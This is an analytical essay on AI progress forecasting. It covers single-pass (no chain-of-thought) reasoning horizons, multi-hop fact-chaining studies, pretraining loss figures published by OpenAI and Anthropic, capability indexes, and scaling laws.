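*Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) is the source of the 3.5-minute figure. Greenblatt needed problems that models hadn't memorized, which ruled out several standard collections. Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80% to 90% of the problems in those collections, and its success didn't depend on their difficulty, as we would expect if it remembered the answers. He therefore assembled 907 problems, mostly from more obscure sources. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, an American competition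 for middle schools, and most of the others came from Hungarian high school contests. Many need little more than basic algebra. On these 907 problems, success fell smoothly as difficulty rose.

To prevent written reasoning, he showed each model ten problems followed directly by their answers. Where the developer's software allowed it, he also began the model's reply with "Answer:", so the answer had to come next. Opus 4.5 got 45% of the problems right this way, compared with about 91% when it could reason first.

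He found that repeating the problem several times, or adding meaningless filler such as the numbers from 1 to 300, raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. Filler gives the model more positions at which to calculate in parallel, though it can't lengthen the chain of dependent steps. In models that benefit fully, the gain is equivalent to about a 1.3-fold increase in the horizon.

Because nobody had timed people on these problems, Greenblatt had Opus 4.5, this time with reasoning, estimate how long each would take the median participant in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students. He then fitted METR's logistic curve, which gave a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5. He found that the horizon had been doubling every nine months.

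The estimated times are the weakest part of the measurement, and Greenblatt wanted real human timings to correct them. As with METR's human times, an error that grows with difficulty would distort the doubling time as well as the horizon. The estimates also mean little below half a minute, where the weakest models' horizons fall, so the early part of the trend is hard to measure. And a minute of a contest student's time isn't equivalent to a minute of a METR contractor's time on unfamiliar code.

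### Chaining facts

Questions that chain several facts test the limit on dependent steps more directly. Researchers call each lookup a hop, so the question about Tesla and the element has two. The difficulty is making sure the model takes both. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" so often that it answers correctly without working out the year. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

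Inventing the facts is a stricter safeguard against memorized answers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments in which models, including GPT-4o, were trained on made-up facts and then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was real. Memorization can't explain those successes, since no training text contained the combination. The failures suggest that a model can store a fact and still be unable to use it in the middle of a calculation.

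Greenblatt returned to real facts in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, with templates designed so that guessing the most common answer would score under 5%. To answer one three-hop question, a model must recall the age at which Pushkin died, find the US state that joined the union in that position, and name its state flower. With filler, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did clearly better than chance on four hops. Gemini's figures are less certain because Google doesn't let users switch its reasoning off. Greenblatt marked any reply that contained reasoning as wrong, and estimated a bit under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the score.

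Not knowing the individual facts doesn't explain the low scores. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated them, it answered all of the two-hop and three-hop questions and over 75% of the four-hop ones correctly, still without writing anything. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in recalling facts partway through the model's layers.

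*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) fits that reading. Models chained facts reliably when the second hop stayed within the range of their training data, but failed when it didn't, even though they had stored both facts correctly. The paper proposes a looped architecture, which runs the text through the same layers more than once before producing a token, giving the result of the first hop another chance to reach the layers that hold the second fact.

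More pretraining helps too, but slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on birth years they could find only through a second person. Every model could answer the one-hop version. On two hops, most were close to random guessing, and only the largest, with eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50%. It lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of background text were added to the question. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested planning on graphs (networks of linked points). Without worked examples, GPT-5.4 could plan five steps ahead, only one more than the much older GPT-4o. With examples, it could plan seven steps ahead but still failed at eight.

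### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and people tracking no-CoT performance soon reported scores well above the trend. Rohan Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compares it with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Subramani suspected that Astra's training data contained the usual test questions, so he wrote new ones. To answer one group of them, a model must identify a capital city, recall which inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The questions differ in how directly they identify the city.

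| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but calling the Danube the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but calling Ulm Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy falls with each extra link, as expected if the model takes the hops one after another and can do only a limited number. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. He tried only 24 prompts, mostly with 20 attempts on each, and says the study isn't very systematic. But 20 attempts are enough to show a gap between 70% and zero, and memorization is unlikely to explain success on questions he had just made up.

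*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* is broader, using 37 benchmarks from an earlier project called Think Fast. Astra was instructed to give its answer in the first token, and the software reported no hidden reasoning. The paper estimates that Astra's 50% horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Think Fast had put GPT-5.5's at three minutes and, using data up to April 2026, had forecast that no-CoT horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

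The new range depends heavily on assumed results. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, but fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. A curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks alone gives a horizon of two and a half hours, with an interval that extends beyond the scale. The analysis therefore adds ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of two to 96 hours, and assumes that Astra would score zero on all of them, which lowers the horizon to 19 minutes. Adding only three gives about 43 minutes, and dropping the benchmarks that are too easy gives nine minutes. Astra probably would fail a 32-hour task if it couldn't write anything down, but the data don't determine how many such tasks to add.

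The raw scores don't depend on that assumption. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. Scores rose from 28% to 92% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics, but only from 25% to 31% on sudoku. Even with the imaginary benchmarks, Astra's horizon at 80% reliability is under two minutes. Subramani notes that Astra also fails chained questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes, so the half-hour horizon averages very uneven abilities.

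### Stronger models or longer reasoning?

A model that answers immediately gets no help from a long chain of thought, so its score might indicate how strong a model pretraining has produced. Later training builds on that model, so a rising score without chain of thought could be early evidence of further gains. *Physics of Language Models* gives this some support, since two-hop ability appeared in its experiments through pretraining alone and only in the largest runs.

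But the models tested have usually also been through reinforcement learning, which changes the same parameters that a single pass uses. Prompting also affects scores. On questions that ask for the sum of two facts, Opus 4.5 went from 65% to 85% when Greenblatt repeated the question five times. Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5, at chaining facts, although Opus 4.5 is better at most other work.

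Architecture may matter most in Astra's case. Subramani describes Astra as a looped transformer and suspects that looping explains much of its improvement, even though the longest chain of computation it can do without writing anything down is apparently within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He says OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, but he doesn't consider that an explanation without a mechanism. If he is right about looping, the improvement is weak evidence of how much better Astra's pretraining was, which pretraining loss measures more directly.

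Comparing growth rates is more useful. Greenblatt found that no-CoT horizons double every nine months, while METR's horizons have doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023. At those rates, no-CoT horizons would grow about sixfold in two years and METR's almost fiftyfold. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that large suggests that reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning produced much of the recent progress. If so, anyone who extends METR's trend is assuming mainly that those two will keep producing gains. Reinforcement learning needs a supply of checkable tasks to train on, and longer reasoning needs customers who will pay for more computation per use.

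Results from the months after Greenblatt's measurement fit this picture. Think Fast's mathematics set contains 897 competition problems listed under Greenblatt's first name and appears to be nearly the same as his own. GPT-5.5 solved 39% of the problems, slightly less than the 45% he had reported for Opus 4.5, though the prompts differed. In roughly the same period, the longest time horizon METR had measured more than doubled, from about five hours to 12.

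Astra breaks the pattern, with a horizon on those problems of 15 or 24 minutes, depending on how the fit treats uncertainty. Opus 4.5's horizon was 3.5 minutes about nine months earlier, which implies a doubling every three to four and a half months. That range includes both of METR's recent doubling times, 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023 and the 3.6 months it reported in November 2026. Few of the problems take a person as long as Astra's estimated horizon, so the fitted curve extends beyond most of its data. One model also doesn't establish a trend, particularly if a new architecture caused a jump that OpenAI can't easily repeat. Still, Astra makes it harder to argue that progress now comes only from longer reasoning, and forecasters who expected a slowdown because of that argument have a reason to move towards earlier dates.

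### How much does the ceiling matter?

A model that can do only a little in one pass may still do much more when it can write out its reasoning. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reports METR's first estimate for the model, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The central estimate is about 80 times Greenblatt's 3.5 minutes, and the bottom of the interval is about 30 times that figure. The tasks again differ, but this is roughly what the theorems would lead us to expect, because a model that can write down its intermediate results needs to do only a little in each pass.

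Errors could spoil a long chain of written reasoning. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and one mistake ruins the answer, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. To complete much longer chains, a model has to notice its mistakes and go back to correct them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognize their errors.

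Being able to do more reasoning in a single pass still helps a model that reasons in writing. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model taking two hops per written step could in principle reason twice as deep in a chain of thought of the same length. A stronger single pass might also help with judgements that people can't easily break into steps, such as a sense that a line of research is going nowhere. Benchmarks made of sudokus and contest problems provide little evidence on whether it does.

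### Is sequential reasoning the missing ability?

In early 2025 a sceptic argued that AGI within ten years was unlikely because language models were bad at reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. On this view, the human brain has one process that produces thoughts and another that assesses them, while language models have only the first, like a clever, well-read person who says whatever comes to mind.

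The sceptic's main example was a puzzle about seven cards. In April 2023, GPT-4 guessed at an answer. After an update that June, it wrote out an argument but usually got a step wrong. By early 2025, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was checking its conclusions and starting again when they failed, but it still submitted a wrong answer. The sceptic estimated that DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's o3 could manage about four reasoning steps that depend on one another, but admitted that the number was a guess. The sceptic thought that the research a person does over ten years needs vastly more steps, and that models might gain one more reliable step every so many months, which would put AGI perhaps 15 years away.

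Critics replied that progress was exponential when measured in human working time, which they considered a better scale than steps. One critic estimated that models could do software tasks that take people about an hour, and expected that length to double every four to six months. Starting from early 2025, that rate gives 11 to 38 hours by November 2026, and METR's latest figure is 27. Hours don't convert directly into steps, but it is hard to see how a model could complete such long programming tasks if it could manage only a few more dependent steps than o3. Astra now seems to manage four or five hops without writing out its reasoning, about as many steps as the sceptic thought o3 could manage with unlimited writing.

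These results are strong evidence against the forecast of slow, steady gains. They are weaker evidence against another part of the sceptic's argument, which distinguishes following a chain of logic from two harder skills: judging which direction is promising when nothing can prove it, and inventing a concept that condenses hundreds of earlier steps into one. Models inherit most of their concepts from human writing, and tasks that a program can score mainly reward following the logic. Neither METR's time horizons nor the no-CoT tests measure the two harder skills well, so someone who expected AI research to stall on them has less reason to change their mind.

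## Pretraining loss and combined test scores

Pretraining loss, unlike a no-CoT score, depends only on the first stage of training, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. The leading AI companies long kept their loss figures secret. In November 2026 OpenAI published its figures, which had begun to fall several times faster that year, and Anthropic published its own 12 days later. But capability indexes, which combine many tests into one score, show no matching change.

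### Predicting the next token

To measure loss, a developer runs the model on text it did not see in training and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that, given the preceding words, a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05, "like" 0.4 and "chocolate" 0.02. The negative logarithms are 3.00, 0.92 and 3.91, and the loss is their average, 2.61. If the model gave "chocolate" 0.04 instead, the loss would be 2.38. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

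Researchers also call this number log-perplexity, because raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A loss of 2.61 is a perplexity of about 14, which means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 14 equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats prediction and compression as the same skill. A program can compress a text by giving short codes to the tokens that a model predicts are likely, so a better predictor makes smaller files. In his view, most other AI techniques harness the intelligence that training on prediction produces. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool and says researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. An ordinary test stops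 distinguishing between models once they score 100%, and loss has no equivalent limit.

### OpenAI's record

Pachocki's post of 22 November gives the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same unseen text from OpenAI's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model reached 0.732.

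These differences are larger than they look. A drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.761 means the typical probability of the correct token rose by 16%. Over a passage of 100 tokens, that compounds to make the whole passage about three million times as probable.

Two days after OpenAI's post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines that meet at a break to the figures, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times faster. According to the Swedish technology site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026), METR later put the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how it fitted the trend.

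The earlier rate of 0.022 is an average of two very different periods. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08 within about a year, at least half the 2026 pace. It then hardly moved. As thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Some of the points on this plateau may come from the same pretraining run. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both have a loss of 0.904, presumably because OpenAI built one on the other. So the loss fell much faster in 2026 than in the years just before, but perhaps not much faster than when OpenAI was last making large pretraining gains.

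### Why did loss start falling faster?

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had spent two years failing to scale up its pretraining. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described Spud, the code name for a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied the accumulated research, and then did a series of larger runs with computing power it previously couldn't use. The dates are consistent with this, since gw puts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticizes METR for omitting it.

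If gw is right, the rate since February 2026 is a poor guide to 2027. The average rate since GPT-4 would be a better guide, because it spreads the delayed gains over the years in which researchers made them. The loss fell by 0.149 in 44 months, or about 0.041 a year, which is nearly twice METR's earlier rate and about a quarter of its later rate.

Another possibility is that AI has begun to speed up pretraining research. Pachocki thinks it is conceivable that as soon as 2027, pretraining will see many fundamental advances in quick succession, like those AI has already produced in mathematics. Progress would then continue at the recent pace or faster. But AI help can't easily explain the start of the break. If a large run takes three or four months, a model released in March 2026 was in training by the end of 2025, and most of the research behind it was done even earlier. AI help could have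 contributed more to the later models.

Measurement could also explain part of the fall. OpenAI concedes that its test set is small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though thezvi doubts it. All the models predicted the same text, so its overall difficulty can't explain the differences between them. A larger problem is that the text is all code from one company. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix among the routine choices that improve a model. A developer who raises that share will usually lower the loss on code, even if the model gets no better at predicting anything else.

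Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, faced this problem when they trained small models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data varied, they compared the models on ten simple benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text. Over the period, better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If OpenAI's progress was similar, its training data changed a great deal between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2, and the loss on one kind of text may exaggerate or hide the improvement.

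OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. Each token then carries more information, so a model that predicts the whole file as well as before has a 5% higher loss per token. GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal about 0.86 on the old scale, and the plateau would hide some real progress. Correcting for this would make the earlier decline steeper and the acceleration smaller, but it would not remove the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

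Anthropic's figures, from a different company and a different test set, help to separate these explanations. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the values from Kaplan's chart:

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
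| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Among the released models, any acceleration is far smaller than OpenAI's. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and less than twice as fast from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. The unreleased models improved faster, at about 0.052 a year, but that rate comes from three models over three months. Drawing one line through both groups would exaggerate the acceleration, because unreleased models appear on the chart before customers can use them. The unreleased August model already had about the same loss as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released later.

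According to Techkoll, METR also sees a less clear acceleration in Anthropic's curve than in OpenAI's, and suggests that this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This supports gw's explanation, because a sharp break would be expected from a company recovering after being stuck but not from one that had improved steadily. Loss fell faster among Anthropic's unreleased models, so there may still be a wider acceleration, which AI help might explain, but it would probably be much smaller than sevenfold.

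### Putting many tests on one scale

Loss covers pretraining only. To compare finished models, forecasters often use a capability index. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from Epoch AI. It uses the same S-shaped logistic function as METR's time horizon:

score of a model on a benchmark = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A fitting procedure sets all the *C*s, *D*s and αs together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

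For example, an easy benchmark might have a difficulty of 0 and a hard one a difficulty of 4, both with an α of 1. A model with a capability of 1 would score 73% on the easy one and 5% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 3 would score 95% and 27%, and one with a capability of 5 would score 99% and 73%. If somebody had tested the weakest model only on the easy benchmark and the strongest only on the hard one, both would have scored 73%. But the middle model's two scores show that the benchmarks are four units apart in difficulty, so the fit would correctly place the other two models four units apart in capability. An index can therefore compare models that never took the same test, over a much wider range than any single benchmark covers.

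Combined test scores have no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI once scored GPT-5 at 2.7 on its index, and at 150 after changing the scale. Anthropic has an internal version of the index called AECI, and Kinniment and colleagues included METR's own index, the MCI, in their November update.

The best models' ECI scores began rising roughly twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI cautions that several things changed within the same few months: developers used more reinforcement learning, and models wrote out their reasoning and used more computation per answer. An index that Epoch AI built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark showed no acceleration. That benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

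A break in the trend for the best models may also come from a single company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that is still running, separates the ECI scores by developer. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, and Anthropic had no similar acceleration until late 2025, when its slope roughly doubled. People have attributed that later break to AI help with research, partly because METR has estimated that progress at Anthropic sped up. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier. If so, someone who counted the two breaks as successive doublings would predict progress at four times the original rate, even though each company had sped up only once.

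### What counts as one unit of progress?

Any claim that AI is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure its ability. On the Celsius scale, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. A sceptic about AI measurement argues that no scale of AI ability has equal units like these. We can usually tell which of two models is better, but not by how much, so we can't say whether progress was faster this year than last.

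How large an improvement in time horizon seems depends on the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 had more than twice the horizon of Opus 4.5. If each extra hour were an equal step in ability, that improvement would be larger than everything AI had achieved up to and including Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is a little over one doubling out of many. ECI scores have risen roughly in a straight line while horizons have grown exponentially, but these trends are compatible because exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Even the logarithmic scale is doubtful, given the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes.

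The units of a capability index come from the fitting assumptions. Under the logistic function, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. The index also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from a shift and a stretch. Without this assumption, the data would determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. A further complication is that test designers aim new benchmarks at tasks that current models do poorly on. The 2024 acceleration appeared in both ECI and time horizons, but if the underlying tests shared faults, this is weaker confirmation than two independent measurements would be.

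Pretraining loss has a floor above zero because some of any text is unpredictable, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows where that floor is. Loss on OpenAI's code fell from 0.91 to 0.761, which removed almost half of the loss above the floor if the floor is 0.6, but only about a quarter if it is 0.3.

The objection is a strong reason not to trust gradual accelerations, because a change of scale can turn a gentle curve into a straight line. A sudden break is harder to dismiss. If ability depended smoothly on loss alone, converting loss into ability would multiply the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, because the loss is the same at both points. The ratio of the slopes would stay at seven, so any smooth scale of ability should show the break too, although noisy data might obscure it. METR finds no break at that point in either ECI or its own index, so the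 more likely explanation is that ability depends on something that loss leaves out.

### The same loss, different abilities

OpenAI's older models show what is missing. The losses in this table come from OpenAI's record and the index scores from Anthropic's AECI, as 机器之心 reports them:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
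| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text but are 22 points apart on the index. For comparison, Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, and Fable 5.2 are 9.5 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Kaplan draws the same conclusion from Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

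If pretraining loss alone determined scores, GPT-4.5 should have beaten o3, but it scored 12 points lower. GPT-4o is the fairer comparison because neither it nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 beat it by 10 points. Lower loss seems to help when the later training is similar.

However, we can't convert a fall in loss into index points at a fixed rate. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by those ten points. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 176.4, loss fell five times as much but the score rose by only 27 points, some of which presumably came from further reinforcement learning. By release date, OpenAI's score rose by about 24 points a year from GPT-4o to o3, while its loss hardly changed, and by only 17 points a year from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, a period that includes the steep fall in loss.

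On 5 December METR proposed an explanation in a research note by Kinniment and two colleagues. According to Techkoll, they think models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use additional output tokens. ECI and METR's index both let models write as much as is useful, so a model can gain points by using its output better even if its loss stays the same. The balance between the two skills has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Suppose that in 2025 better use of output added 15 points and better prediction added two, and that in 2026 the figures were reversed. The index would rise by 17 points in both years, and only the loss curve would show a break.

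METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports. It requires that gains from longer output slowed at about the time gains from pretraining grew. That would be quite a coincidence, unless OpenAI had moved researchers and computing power from one to the other. But the hypothesis also implies a jump in 2026 on tests that forbid extra output, and GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT scores were far above the trend. A new architecture might have caused that jump and could also have lowered the loss.

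### From a fall in loss to a date

Pachocki connects particular losses to particular abilities. He says OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. How soon OpenAI gets there depends on which past rate continues. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 in November 2026:

| Yearly fall in loss | Period it comes from | Reaches 0.70 | Reaches 0.68 |
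|---|---|---|---|
| 0.156 | since February 2026 | April 2027 | May 2027 |
| 0.041 | GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra | May 2028 | November 2028 |
| 0.022 | 2022 to early 2026 | August 2029 | July 2030 |

The slowest row already looks doubtful, because OpenAI's unreleased model has covered almost half the distance to 0.70. The middle row would also be too slow for the next model or two if OpenAI still has unused research or computing power.

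None of these gives a date for transformative AI, or even for an Automated Coder. Pachocki identified what models could do at a loss of 0.76 only after they had done it, and nobody has shown that future losses can be used to predict new abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, noted in a comment that thezvi quotes that no one predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Losses are also specific to each company's code, so Anthropic's 0.225 does not mean that its model is three times as good at prediction as OpenAI's.

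A forecaster also can't assume that an important milestone requires lower pretraining loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that later training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a Superhuman AI Researcher, in which case loss could stop falling without delaying that milestone much.

Companies could cause such a halt deliberately. Pachocki published the record partly to propose that they agree not to go below certain losses until they can monitor their models better. Under such an agreement, loss would be a less reliable guide to progress. Customers don't pay for low loss, so, as Kaplan points out, a developer could make the figure look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing the end of pretraining in ways that later training makes up for. In an extreme example from Larsen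 and colleagues, a capable model that never writes the letter Z would give zero probability to any token containing one, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite.

The faster fall in loss weakens one argument for long timelines, which was that pretraining had stopped producing gains by 2025 and progress would end when reinforcement learning ran out of suitable tasks. Pretraining is improving again, at least at OpenAI, and developers can apply reinforcement learning to stronger models than before. This is a reason to expect the index trend to continue for another year or two, but not a reason to make it seven times steeper. Better pretraining may also explain the fall in loss, GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT scores and the new mathematics, so a forecaster should not count them as three separate surprises.

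## Training scale and when larger runs become possible

Developers can lower pretraining loss by using more computation, and they can estimate the reduction before they start a run. That computation requires data centres, the largest of which take about two years to build. Forecasters can therefore estimate how large training runs will be over the next few years, even though they can't yet test the models those runs will produce.

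### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's loss to the size of the run. In its simplest form:

loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *C*^α

*C* is the compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the run. *E* is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and *A* and α are fitted constants.

The best-known early study of how loss changes with scale is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). It found that loss fell smoothly as parameters, text or compute increased, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The model's proportions, such as its depth and width, hardly mattered. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. The equation set no lower limit on the loss, though Kaplan and his colleagues noted that the curve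 would have to flatten eventually.

A developer also has to decide how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so doubling either one doubles the compute required. Kaplan and his colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of the existing model Gopher, on four times as much text. It used the same amount of compute as Gopher and performed better.

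One of their fitted equations was wrong, because the fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and got:

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ *N*^0.3478 + 2,085.43 ÷ *D*^0.3658

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The table applies the equation to Chinchilla and to two hypothetical models with the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

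| Compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 |
| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 |
| 10,000 times as much | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.848 |

Each hundredfold increase removes a little over half of the remaining loss above the floor, so the first lowers the loss by 0.088 and the next by only 0.038. Progress therefore depends on multiplying compute, and adding the same number of chips every year would produce less and less improvement. Developers have so far been able to keep multiplying their compute, so these diminishing returns don't show that progress is about to end.

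The equation predicts only loss, and only for a given way of training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical models and warns that their slopes can differ between setups. A developer who finds better data or a better architecture moves to a new curve.

### Effective compute

Forecasters use effective compute to measure the combined effect of larger training runs and better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software, which includes algorithms and data. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's did to reach the same ability, a run of 10²⁶ operations this year is equivalent to a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations with last year's methods.

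The efficiency gain is much harder to measure than the compute. The usual estimate of about threefold a year comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who analysed models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates, in which the compute requirement halves every six to eight months. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, got a lower figure from a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The contest began only in 2024, but he treats its total gain of roughly 30-fold as a stand-in for all progress since GPT-2's release in 2019. Spread over seven years, that is about 1.6-fold a year with model size and data held fixed. Adding rough estimates for better data raises it to about 2.2-fold.

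At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It measured how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. That compute is easier to reduce once another developer has reached the same level, because followers can train on the output of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the stronger model's ability with 3% of the compute. The leading company has no stronger model to copy, so 60-fold is the wrong rate for forecasting the best model's abilities. Ho's personal guess, in his article for Epoch AI, is that overall software progress is around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

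Multiplying the two factors also assumes that they are independent, and there is evidence that they aren't. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's group had estimated for 2012 to 2023. In small models, the inventions they tested produced a combined gain of less than tenfold. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced, grew with the size of the training run.

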